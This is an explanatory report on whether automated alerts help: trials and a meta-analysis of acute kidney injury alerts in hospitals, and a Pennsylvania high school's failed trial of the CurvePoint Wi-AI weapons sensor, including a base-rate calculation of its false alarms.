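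The trial by Aklilu and colleagues is the most relevant to verification because experts reviewed every alert. They wrote advice for all the patients, but it was sent only to the clinicians of a randomly chosen group. Clinicians who never saw the advice still carried out about a quarter of it. Sending it changed whether a recommendation was carried out in only about one case in ten, so the experts' work had little chance to help patients.

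A 2026 trial, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used a machine-learning score to identify patients at risk of acute kidney injury. A high enough score triggered a visit from a kidney specialist before the injury began. According to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, the visits did not prevent rises in creatinine among the 180 patients. A trial that small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

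*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Mortality was 4% lower with alerts, a difference that could be due to chance. Kidney injury worsened in somewhat fewer patients with alerts, but results conflicted between the randomised trials and the other studies. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, though Chen and colleagues rate that evidence as very low certainty.

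Even an accurate alert is useful only if acting on it prevents harm. If doctors have no effective treatment, or would have done the same things without the alert, missing it does almost no harm.

Useless alerts still take up attention. The 2021 trial generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, including those the software recorded without displaying. On this evidence, a hospital would lose little by turning off a pop-up that only reports kidney injury. The drug alerts should be tested again, because their result is compatible with anything from a 17% reduction in bad outcomes to a 1% increase. Both of Wilson's trials assigned patients automatically, and a hospital could test its existing alerts the same way.

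### Hempfield's weapons sensor

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a weapons sensor and decided not to put it into operation. The system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%," superintendent Mark Holtzman said. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, describes the school as a test site and says the company does not currently support operational use anywhere.

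The trial's terms made it easier to stop. According to StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, CurvePoint offered its first schools a contract under which they would agree on acceptance criteria and bring the system online only if it met them. Hempfield will get its money back because it never launched the system full-time.

Even the promised performance would have been poor for a school. Smith told StateScoop that the system would be 95% accurate at detecting weapons, with a false-positive rate that he thought was below 4%. Suppose 1,500 students enter a school each morning and the sensor flags 4% of those without a gun. Staff would have to check about 60 false alarms every day. If a student brought a gun once in 100 school days, only about one alert in 6,300 would be true.

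A school would do better to set a maximum number of false alarms a day and a minimum share of test weapons that the sensor must find. Someone other than the vendor should count both. No independent party had audited the system when StateScoop published its report. TechSpot gives no count of Hempfield's false alarms or of any test weapons found, so outsiders can't tell whether a higher threshold would have made the sensor usable.

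The school still uses its OpenGate walk-through detectors. In September 2026 the district was adding them at all five of its elementary schools for $121,000, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). The district should count false alarms and missed test weapons for those detectors too.
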